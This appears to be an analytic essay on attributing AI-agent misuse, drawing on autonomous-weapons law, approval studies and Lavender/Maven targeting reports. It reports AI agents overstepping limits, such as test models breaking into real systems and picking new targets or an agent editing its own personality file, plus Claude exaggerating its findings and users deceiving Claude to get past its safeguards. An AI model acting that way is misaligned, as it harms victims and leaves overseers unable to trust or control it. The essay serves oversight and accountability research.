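Grouping victims brings back the problem Article 36 warned about, because a group can grow until it covers the whole campaign. An assessor should therefore group only victims whom the same instruction covers and whom the agent treated in much the same way. If the agent began to threaten people who had stopped paying, or contacted their children, those acts would need a separate finding. No fixed number of differences makes a group too varied to assess together, just as no fixed distance makes Article 36's vehicles too spread out for one judgement. But 300 people who received the same story make a much better group than 300 who lost money in a dozen different ways.

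The same approach works when an attack on one organisation reaches many others. The attackers breached the software provider to reach its customers, so that decision covers the roughly 200 customers as a group, even if nobody read their names. The hacktivist's attack on a media outlet is less clear-cut. A script planted on the outlet's website collected technical details from thousands of readers' browsers, while the hacktivist searched specifically for the editorial staff's logins. Planting the script affected both groups, but the search is evidence of a further decision to target the staff.

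## Checking what the person knew and could foresee

After settling which victim a finding concerns, an assessor can ask what the user knew when they set the agent to work and what they could have expected it to do to that victim. Both questions matter a great deal in the weapons debate, because a commander should not launch a weapon without being able to tell what it will do. This check needs some changes for AI agents, because a user may have directed an agent even if they couldn't tell what it would do.

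### What a commander has to understand

Article 36 wants a commander to have accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the setting. Knowing the weapon means knowing which objects it will treat as targets, intended or not, and how it applies force, because a heavy explosive with a wide blast endangers more people than a narrowly focused charge. With this information, the commander can estimate the likely outcomes and judge whether the attack would be lawful.

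*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) quotes a similar passage from the Geneva expert group's 2018 work. The operator would have to "know the characteristics of the weapons system", be assured that they suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions.

Devitt illustrates the role of knowledge with two archers. The expert sets up the shot, senses the wind changing and releases the arrow during a lull. The novice may want to hit the bullseye just as much, but cannot guide the arrow there and fires without thinking about the wind. Devitt concludes that the expert has meaningful control and the novice does not. If something unforeseeable spoils the expert's shot, the miss is bad luck rather than incompetence.

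A person can also be right without knowing. In another of Devitt's examples, a soldier sees Médecins Sans Frontières helping somebody and concludes that the person is a civilian. The soldier is right, but only by luck, because the organisation helps fighters too. Similarly, a user who assumed that an agent would attack only one company may have been right by luck. The assumption is better evidence of understanding if the user had a reason for it, such as having limited which systems the agent could reach.

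### A predictable machine and a predictable result

A predictable machine can still produce an unpredictable result, because the result also depends on the machine's surroundings. An anti-tank mine is about as predictable as a weapon can be, since it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. But the soldier who buries it cannot know whether a tank or a bus will drive over it next year. Conversely, nobody can tell what an erratic AI agent will try, but it can't do much damage on a computer with no network connection.

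The accidents in Anthropic's 2026 hacking tests included both kinds of surprise. One model attacked the real owner of a fictional company's web domain. It was pursuing its assigned target, but the testers were wrong about the setting. Another model could not reach its assigned target and chose a new one, breaking into another company.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because the model kept attacking the domain's owner after it had recognised that the system was real. Its instructions may have led it to that point, but nobody at Anthropic wanted it to continue. An operation that starts with a mistake about the setting can therefore later involve a choice of the agent's own.

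Article 36 acknowledges that commanders already accept some uncertainty about what their weapons will do, so an assessor should not demand complete foresight from a user either. Surprises are also normal in hacking. The ICRC points out that autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime partly because the enemy tries to hack and deceive them, and defenders may well do the same to an agent breaking into their network.

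### Effects that commanders must anticipate and limit

IHL turns part of this into a prohibition, which the ICRC explains separately for weapons and attacks. A weapon is unlawful by nature if, in the circumstances where people would normally use it, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. An attack with a lawful weapon can still be indiscriminate because of where or how somebody uses it.

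The December 2025 draft from Geneva would have banned the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The July 2026 draft kept this ban as paragraph 32, according to the ICRC's working paper. This ban is narrower than the one on unpredictable weapons that the ICRC also wanted, because whether it applies depends on the circumstances of the attack as well as on the weapon.

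The ICRC calls the use of a weapon whose user cannot understand, predict or explain its output "tantamount to blind firing". It also doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm if its behaviour can only be predicted as a set of probabilities. Taken literally, this second standard seems too strict, since artillery officers also rely on probabilities when they estimate how widely shells will scatter. The harder problem is that nobody may know the probabilities for a new system in new surroundings. Users of AI agents are often in this position, because the same instruction can lead an agent to do different things on different days.

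Another question is who must be able to understand the system. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected to the deletion of a requirement that effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The July draft did include all four qualities, though they applied to the system's operation and functioning. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair acknowledged in September that some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms.

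The most useful words in the deleted sentence for an investigator are "to those responsible for their use". A provider's engineers may be able to explain an action that baffled the user, but an investigator can learn very little from their explanation about what the user expected.

### When the system changes its own task

A commander can anticipate only the effects of the task they set, so a forecast is of little use if the weapon can change the task. The Geneva measure against significant changes to a system's mission parameters addresses this problem. The Chair later preferred the word "material" because they considered terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous.

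It is still unclear which changes are material. For an AI agent, a better test than the one lawyers often use is whether the change affects who is harmed, what they lose or what the operation is for. Lawyers often call a fact material if it could have affected somebody's decision, which works badly for misuse. Suppose an agent adds a ransom demand to a theft, and the user would gladly have approved it. The lawyers' test would not count the change as material, because it would not have affected the user's decision. But the user never made any decision about a ransom, and direction depends on the decisions people made rather than those they would have made if asked.

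MJ Rathbun's ability to edit its own personality file is close to what the Geneva measure was meant to prevent. If the agent added the combative lines, its later behaviour followed instructions that no person gave it. If the user wrote them, or noticed them and left them in place, the attack on Scott Shambaugh looks more like the user's work. The case of the Russian espionage group behind GTG-20006 is easier to judge because people edited the standing instructions.

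### Questions for a delegated operation

An assessor can turn these requirements into four questions about a past operation:

1. What did the user's instructions say, including any standing files?
2. What had the user seen this agent do before?
3. Which outcomes lay within the instructions?
4. Did the agent add a goal, a target or a means?

The wording of a prompt isn't enough to answer the first question, because users lie to agents. Anthropic reports that the people behind GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was doing defensive testing. If an assessor accepted those claims, the entire espionage campaign would be a departure from the instructions. The assessor should compare what the agent did with what the user actually wanted, which may have to be inferred from the choice of targets and what the user did with the results.

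Earlier runs are often the best evidence of what a person could foresee. A user who has watched an agent get into ten companies by tricking their staff can expect it to try that again at the next one. But the assessor needs to know what the user actually saw, which may be much less than the logs contain. A new version of the model may also behave differently from the one the user watched.

The agent's reports can also mislead its user. In GTG-1002, Claude exaggerated its findings and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. A user who believes every report does not know what the agent has done, even when a report is true, because they would have believed a false one just as readily. GTG-1002's users checked the results, which suggests they had learned how unreliable the agent could be. An investigator should be equally careful with the campaign's documentation, since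 Claude wrote that too.

The last two questions belong together because an addition only matters if it takes the operation outside what the user asked for. Most choices of method don't do that. Turkey's reading of the Geneva measure, which allows a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person authorised earlier, is sensible here, since a user who delegates a break-in has normally left the choice of software flaw to the agent. But a method can matter if it changes the harm, which is also why Article 36 wants commanders to know how a weapon applies force. Copying files quietly and destroying the server they are on may give the user the same data, but the victim loses far more if the server is destroyed.

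### "Find a way into this company"

Suppose a user types "find a way into this company" and names the company. The instruction specifies the victim and the immediate result, but not the method. The table shows how an assessor might treat some of the agent's possible next actions if there were no other evidence of what the user wanted.

| What the agent does | What it adds | Did the user direct this? |
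|---|---|---|
| Exploits a flaw in the company's website | A method | Yes |
| Breaks into the company's IT supplier to get access | A second victim | Unclear |
| Copies the customer database once it is inside | A further goal | Unclear |
| Encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom | A further goal and a new kind of harm | Probably not |
| Fails, and breaks into an unrelated company | A new target | No |

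Foreseeability is most useful in the two unclear rows. An experienced hacker would know that attackers often reach a company through its suppliers, so one who gave the instruction without excluding suppliers probably accepted that route. A beginner may never have heard of it. The customer database is similar, because people usually break into a company for some further purpose. If the user had asked the day before what customer records sell for, the copying would look much more like part of the plan.

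In the other rows, foreseeability makes little difference. A beginner who doesn't know what a software flaw is has still directed the break-in through the website. An experienced user might have known that the agent sometimes goes after other targets, but the attack on the unrelated company would still be the agent's choice.

The last row also doesn't change the finding for the first. If the agent attacks the named company for two hours, fails and then moves on to another, the user still directed the failed attack. That direction ended when the agent changed targets. An assessor should therefore identify when the agent departed from the user's direction, and not let one departure decide the finding for the whole operation.

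### "Make money online"

The instruction "make money online" leaves the method almost entirely open. An agent could follow it by designing T-shirts, reselling concert tickets or defrauding pensioners. Suppose it tries T-shirts for a day, sells none and turns to fraud. A prosecutor could say that the fraud was within the instruction, and the user could reply that the agent thought of it. Both would be right, because the user set no limits on how to make the money and the agent chose fraud itself.

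The wording alone supports a finding that the user directed an attempt to make money, but not that the user directed a fraud. By contrast, the user in the earlier example, who asked an agent to defraud lonely people over 70, chose the crime and the kind of victim and let the agent choose only the individual victims.

Other evidence may narrow what the instruction could mean. The criminal behind GTG-2002 also wanted to make money, but wrote a file of preferred attack methods and rules for prioritising targets, which made clear that the money was to come from attacks. A user who gives the agent a list of stolen card numbers has also indicated how it should earn money.

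The same instruction can mean something different once the user knows what the agent has done. If the agent reports on Tuesday that it has defrauded twelve people, and the user restarts it on Wednesday with "make money online", the instruction now means something like "carry on". That is good evidence that the user directed Wednesday's frauds. It is much weaker evidence that they directed Tuesday's, though it may suggest that they didn't mind. MJ Rathbun's user left the agent running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh, which would have counted against them if the agent had attacked somebody else in that time. It shows much less about who was behind the first attack.

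### How often agents go beyond their instructions

An investigator who hears "the agent did that by itself" will want to know how often agents do such things. When Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests, it found real break-ins in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Only one of the six clearly involved a model that gave up on its assigned target and found another.

This rate is very low, but it counts only one severe kind of departure, not smaller ones such as using a method the testers had ruled out. It would also be higher if it excluded any runs in which the model could not reach a real system. The models had instructions to hack something, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an agent with a vague commercial goal commits a crime. For misreporting in GTG-1002, Anthropic gives no rate and uses only the words "frequently" and "occasionally".

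An investigator can usually learn more about a particular case by rerunning the same agent than from a general rate, which would not settle the case. The reruns would use the same instructions in a sealed copy of the original setting, and the investigator would count how often the agent does the same thing. Suppose an agent demanded a ransom and the user denies ordering it. The agent demands a ransom in 2 of 100 reruns with the known instructions, and in 90 of 100 with an explicit order added. The demand is then 45 times as likely if the user gave the order.

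How damning that is depends on how common such orders are. If only one comparable user in 100 would have given the order, the probability that this one did is 0.01 × 0.9 divided by (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 31%. The agent probably acted without an order, even though it rarely does so. The figures are invented, and in a real case the share of users who give such orders would be largely a guess.

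Reruns are also limited because the provider may have withdrawn the model, and nobody can fully recreate a victim's network as it was at the time. Reruns show what somebody with a laboratory and plenty of time could have predicted. The user had neither, so a result that appears in 60 of 100 reruns may still have surprised them.

### Users who do not know or do not care

In war, it makes sense to say that Devitt's novice archer lacks control, because the novice should not have fired. In a misuse case, the same reasoning would give the most ignorant user the best defence, just as ICRAC's conditions would most help the least attentive user.

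Anthropic expects agents to let less experienced groups attempt attacks that used to require a skilled team. A user in such a group may be unable to read the agent's code, name the flaw it exploited or say which country the server was in. This matters little if they asked for a break-in at a named company and got one. An assessor should separate ignorance of the means, which is normal whenever people delegate work, from ignorance of the result. Only ignorance of the result is good evidence that the user did not direct what happened, and only if the result was also outside what they had asked for.

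Recklessness is harder to judge, because a reckless user has no particular result in mind. Suppose someone types "make money online, I don't care how, and don't tell me about it", and the agent commits fraud. A reasonable finding is that the user launched the operation and accepted criminal methods, while the agent chose fraud and picked the victims. A court may treat the user as just as blameworthy as someone who ordered the fraud. But the finding should still show who made the choice, because the provider also needs to know that its agent turned to fraud without a specific request.

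A user who forgot to set any limits differs from one who refused to hear about the results, though their instructions may be identical. The assessor would need evidence of indifference, such as an order not to report back or the user's failure to act after reading about the first few victims. Without it, the assessor should find only that the user started the agent.

A person can foresee a result without directing it. A shop may know that its AI customer service agent insults about one customer in 10,000, and keep using it because the insults are rare. The shop can foresee that the agent will insult somebody this month, but nobody at the shop decided to insult anyone.

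Foreseeability therefore fails as a test of direction by itself, since a person can direct a result without understanding it or foresee one without directing it. It carries over from the weapons standard only as a way to interpret an instruction that doesn't clearly cover what the agent did. Departure from instructions carries over much better. It is the best single sign that direction has ended, because the assessor can compare what the person decided with what the agent did, regardless of how much the person understood. This only works when the instructions had some limits and the assessor can find out what they were.

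## Checking whether the person's approvals were real decisions

An instruction rarely covers everything an agent does, so an investigator will often look at what the user approved along the way. Suppose the agent that stole the retailer's customer records asked before it wiped the backup server, and the user typed "yes". That approval makes the deletion look like the user's decision, even though they had never mentioned the server. Whether it was their decision depends on what they knew and considered before they approved it. The operator in Article 36's example, who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, approves every shot but never considers whether to fire.

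Even the American delegation in Geneva, whose government dislikes the word "control", has said that an operator who only approves strikes reflexively exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Recognising such an operator from the outside is harder than agreeing on this point.

### Sharkey's five levels

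Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, sorts weapons by what they leave to the person supervising them. Sharkey chairs ICRAC, the academics' group whose demanding conditions for control came up earlier, and adapted the levels from research on how people supervise machinery:

1. A person deliberates about the target before starting an attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a person picks from it.
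3. A program picks the target, and the attack waits for a person's approval.
4. A program picks the target, and the attack goes ahead unless a person vetoes it in time.
5. A program picks the target and attacks by itself.

Sharkey considers the first level ideal and the second acceptable if the person has time to think, though people are tempted to take whatever is at the top of a ranked list. He considers the other three unacceptable. His argument relies on psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. When people think automatically, they settle on one answer, suppress doubt, accept suggestions readily, and ignore evidence that isn't in front of them. In one of Sharkey's examples, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile fighter, but a glance around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Stress and hurry disrupt deliberate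 thinking, so an operator with seconds to answer will mostly think automatically.

For the third level, Sharkey cites M. L. Cummings's experiment with software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation were significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The fourth level has the further fault that silence counts as consent, which undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians.

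Amoroso and Tamburrini slightly modify these levels and propose "if-then" rules for choosing among them. The level the law requires would depend on the mission, the place and how the weapon works.

The levels fit AI agents fairly well. An agent's request for approval to run a command is at the third level, as were GTG-1002's approval points. A user who watches the agent work and can interrupt it is at the fourth. But like the "loop" labels, the levels leave out what the person actually does. Someone approving a target that a program picked could spend a day investigating it, while someone choosing from a list could do so by habit.

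### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of approval in name only in war is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It describes a program called Lavender that learned the characteristics of known militants and then rated almost everybody in Gaza from 1 to 100. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer, identified as B., reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day, and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

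The officers who approved Lavender's targets only checked that each target was a man, which they could tell from a voice. This matters more than the 20 seconds usually quoted for the check. The army's own sample had found that about 10% of the people Lavender marked did not belong to Hamas. Known mistakes included police officers, relatives of militants, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Checking for a male voice would not catch a man marked in error, however long the officer listened.

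The IDF, Israel's army, replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a system or a list of people whom the army may attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This reply and B.'s account could both be true, because the army was describing its rules and B. was describing what people did. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds.

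Others doubt the figure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later Washington Post reporting and think the story that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

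Elliott tries to test them with the army's public figures. In the first 100 hours the air force struck 3,600 targets, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. That would give a lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but far longer than 20 seconds. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that not every target needs a lawyer's review. The figures also cover only the first four days of the war, and +972 Magazine reports that the army gave officers general permission to rely on Lavender about two weeks in. They are therefore weak evidence of how officers used it.

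If the magazine's account is right, people made the real decisions before the approval stage. After intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred names, the army accepted a 10% error rate and told officers to treat the output more or less as an order. B. also said that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower ratings. Whoever set the rating threshold had far more influence on who died than the officer listening for a man's voice. Kahn and colleagues say something similar about commanders, so the two accounts disagree less about who was in charge than about how the officers spent their time.

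### Experiments on machine advice

To measure how often people approve a machine's mistakes, researchers need to know how many mistakes there were. They know this in an experiment because they plant the mistakes, but nobody knows it in an interview study.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as its wing and tail shape. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most of the real rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The suggestions were right or wrong at random. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in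 testing.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. In the researchers' model, the rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, while a lot makes them more careful.

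But changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice was wrong. Switching may even have been sensible for most of these people, since they averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5 in practice, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, but those totals include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated from their model that when the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

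They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but that figure, which would make too little trust a much bigger problem than too much, is probably too high. The number of trials they counted is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, including rounds in which it agreed with the participant. People who were right from the start and kept their answer may therefore have been counted as rejecting the AI.

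Most people who got wrong advice did not follow it, which is a better result than we would expect from Sharkey's argument. However, they had all committed to an answer before they got the machine's advice. A user who is asked to approve an agent's action usually sees the agent's proposal first and has no answer of their own to compare it with, so the experiment may well underestimate how readily such a user would accept a mistake.

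Overruling a machine doesn't guarantee a good decision either. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. The decision was terrible, but a finding of direction concerns whether the crew made it themselves, and they clearly did.

### A thousand targets in a day

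Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, uses AI to combine data from many sensors and help identify targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

The 86 seconds is the gap between one strike and the next, not the time somebody had to consider each target, because many people can review targets at once. If each review took two hours, strikes could still follow one another every 86 seconds with about 83 reviews under way at any moment. Kahn and colleagues mention an American unit in which twenty people using Maven matched the targeting work of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If twenty people had been on duty throughout the day in Iran,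 each target could have had about 29 minutes of somebody's time. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war started, in which case the 24 hours would measure how long the bombing took, not the reviewing.

If a single commander had to approve every strike that day, that commander had less than 86 seconds on average for each, even without sleeping. To learn more, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed targets, when they did so, and whether they reviewed them one at a time.

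A strike in the same war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that the company's head, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

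Several of these accounts could be true together, but they have different implications for whoever approved the strike. If the file described the school as a military building, even a careful reviewer might have approved the strike, and the fault lies mostly with the people who kept the file. If the reviewer also had a warning and ignored it, they had the information and the opportunity to refuse. Amodei's statement places a person at the end of the process, but that person could have been misled by the file, ignored a warning, or approved the strike without really reviewing it.

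### How people approve an agent's work

The figures for AI agents are much better than those for targeting, although most come from one provider. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, which then asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

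Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, because the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which takes some attention. But experienced users didn't interrupt about nine in ten turns, and we can't tell from these figures whether anybody was watching during them.

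Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Both cases are at Sharkey's third level, since the agent proposes and the person approves. People probably reject plans more often because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do next, while a single command is often a line of code in the middle of a larger task. An approved plan is therefore considerably better evidence that the person made a decision than an approved command is.

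A 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

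The result calls for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these approvals with "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks actions that look risky and allows the rest. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, but readily believed that constant requests wear people down.

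An approval alone should hardly change an investigator's mind about whether the user wanted a dangerous action. In Anthropic's test, people who had no reason to want such an action approved it 86.4% of the time. Even if a user who wants the action always approves it, an approval is only about 1.16 times as likely from that user as from one who doesn't want it, and the ratio falls to about 1.05 after 50 requests. A refusal is much more informative, because a user who refuses a bad request has almost certainly read it.

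A log may also contain approvals that nobody gave at the time. Users can write rules that approve a whole category of commands in advance, and by June 2026 about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written at least one. Some rules allow almost anything, such as one that approves any Python program. Writing such a rule is a decision, but a very general one that the user may have made months earlier for another project.

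Whether missing approvals reflect a user's decision also depends on the date. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Before then, a user had to take some step to remove approvals, and an investigator could at least ask why. A user who started later and never changed the settings may have no approvals in the log without having chosen to remove them.

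### What European law asks of a reviewer

Civilian law already has rules against using people who only appear to decide. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the computer suggests. Human involvement has to be more than "a token gesture" and must come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision.

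The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to make a contract. The court considered what determined the outcome in practice, even though the lender's staff formally had the last word.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse what the system produces. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

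The Act, as passed in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Anyone citing Article 14 about a particular event will need to check which date applied to the system.

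The GDPR is a more useful model for an investigator than Article 14 of the AI Act, because its test concerns how an organisation reached a particular decision. A company could comply fully with Article 14 and still employ a reviewer who approves everything, much as the Geneva text now requires only that commanders *can* understand their weapons. The GDPR guidelines' reference to authority is also useful, because an employee may read every file closely and still not be making the decision if their manager won't let them reject the computer's output.

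### Signs of a real decision

The evidence from targeting, experiments and coding suggests five things to look for in the record of an approval:

| Sign | What suggests a real decision | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | The user had time to read what was on the screen | A long delay may be a coffee break |
| Information shown | The request named the victim and the likely effect | The agent wrote the request and may have got it wrong |
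| Rate of refusal | The user turned down some requests, especially bad ones | Perhaps nearly all of them deserved a "yes" |
| Edits made | The user changed a target, a sum or a message before approving | The changes may be trivial |
| Whether "no" was a live option | A refusal would have prevented the action | The agent might have found another way to do it |

Approval time is better evidence that a user did not consider a request than that they did. People read about 240 words a minute, so a user who approves a 400-word request in three seconds has not read or considered it. A user who takes five minutes may have considered it or may have been doing something else. How much time is enough also depends on the decision. GTG-1002's users spent between two and twenty minutes on their reviews, which is ample for deciding whether to use a password but not for checking the contents of a database.

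Edits are the strongest of the five signs, because they contain something that came from the person. If an agent drafts a ransom note for $500,000 and the user changes it to $300,000 before it goes out, the user must have read at least that line and had an opinion about it. Fixing a typo also shows that the user read the note, but not that they thought about the demand. A choice between options is useful for a similar reason, since picking the second of three is harder to do by reflex than typing "yes", though someone who always picks the first may still be acting by reflex. When Claude Code stopped work on its own, the most common reason (35% of stops) was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

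To judge whether the person could really have refused, the investigator has to find out what happened after refusals. Some agents respond by looking for another way to get the same result, which helps only if the user objected to the method. In other cases, the agent has already done most of the work before it asks. Other people can also put pressure on the person to approve. B. told +972 Magazine that superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us", so an officer who rejected a large share of Lavender's suggestions might not have kept the job for long. The same could be true of a junior member of a fraud gang who operates the agent while somebody else sets the quota.

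### Unread approvals and the person who wanted the result

These signs apply almost unchanged to agents as well as weapons, but their consequences differ. An unread approval counts against a commander or a lender because both had a duty to consider the decision. In a misuse case, it should not be a defence any more than other kinds of inattention are.

Suppose a user tells an agent to break into a named company by any means it can find, then approves 200 commands without reading any of them. The approvals don't show that the user chose a particular flaw or password. But the user chose the company and the break-in, and accepted any method when giving the instruction. That instruction is the basis for finding that the user directed the break-in, so the finding would be the same if the agent had never asked for approval.

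The quality of an approval matters when the agent proposes an act the instruction did not cover, because the approval may then be the only link between the user and the act. In the retailer case, the instruction did not cover wiping the backup server. Suppose the request to wipe it was the sixtieth that evening, consisted of a long line of code, and got a "yes" within a second. The investigator should find that the user directed the theft but probably did not decide to destroy the backups, even if a court holds the user responsible for the damage. If the request had instead described the permanent loss of the backups in plain words, and the user had answered a minute later "yes, but do it after you've copied the records", the user would have decided on the deletion as much as on the theft.

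## Checking whether anyone could stop the operation in time

A user who never considered an approval may still have been able to stop the agent. In the retailer case, someone who typed "yes" without reading might have noticed the backup server disappearing and shut the agent down, if there was time. A prosecutor will probably argue that the suspect could have ended the operation at any point, and the suspect will probably answer that it was over before they looked.

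### The duty to call off an attack

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a commander's duties continue after the decision to attack. Paragraph 2(b) requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. According to the ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, the duty applies to any attack that turns out to be prohibited. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, says the parties cannot rely only on their earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. If a commander orders a strike on a warehouse and then learns that families are sheltering there, the commander can no longer rely on the original judgement.

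The rule helps only if someone notices the problem while they can still act. That is much more likely over a day than during a shell's flight, which supports Article 36's view that only long-running systems may need someone able to intervene.

Under the deactivation measure in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, a weapon that nobody can contact would pass if it shuts itself down. AI agents have rough equivalents, such as a time limit, a spending cap or a password that expires. These work when nobody is watching, but somebody has to set them. A user who gives an agent a two-hour limit has decided how long the operation can last, which is modest evidence of direction even if they never check on the agent again.

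### How fast is fast enough

An intervention is timely if a person can notice the problem, decide what to do and do it before the harm is complete. Whether an hour's delay is acceptable therefore depends on how quickly the operation could cause that harm.

Suppose an agent makes three requests a second to its model, and a supervisor who checks on it once an hour needs five minutes to work out what is happening and one minute to shut it down. The agent makes 10,800 requests between checks. If it starts something harmful at a random moment, the supervisor arrives 30 minutes later on average and stops it after 36 minutes, when it has made 6,480 requests. In the worst case, the agent runs for 66 minutes and makes 11,880 requests before the supervisor stops it.

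If the harm takes *H* minutes to complete, the supervisor has to arrive within the first *H* − 6 minutes to stop it. The probability of that is (*H* − 6) ÷ 60 when *H* is between 6 and 66, 0 when *H* is smaller, and 1 when it is larger.

| What the agent does | Time it takes | Chance of stopping it before it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Wipes a backup server | 10 seconds | None |
| Copies a customer database | 30 minutes | 40% |
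| Sends 2,000 fraudulent emails | 50 minutes | 73% |
| Takes over a company's cloud systems | 3 hours | Certain |

The first three times are invented, while the last is roughly how long one attacker linked to ShinyHunters took.

Even these percentages overstate the supervisor's ability to stop the operation in time. If the supervisor stops the copying after 20 minutes, the agent will already have two-thirds of the records. Five minutes is also far too short to read 10,800 requests, which would take three hours at one second each. The supervisor would have to rely on a summary, which the agent probably wrote and may have got wrong.

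More frequent checks help only with the slower harms. Checking every 24 minutes would be just enough to catch the copying, but no schedule would save the backup server, because the supervisor needs six minutes even when already at the screen. An automatic block on deleting backups could save it. An approval point could too, because the agent has to wait for an answer, provided the person actually considers the request. As in Singapore's air defence example, a person can usefully intervene only before the harmful act begins.

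### Losing the power to stop and giving it up

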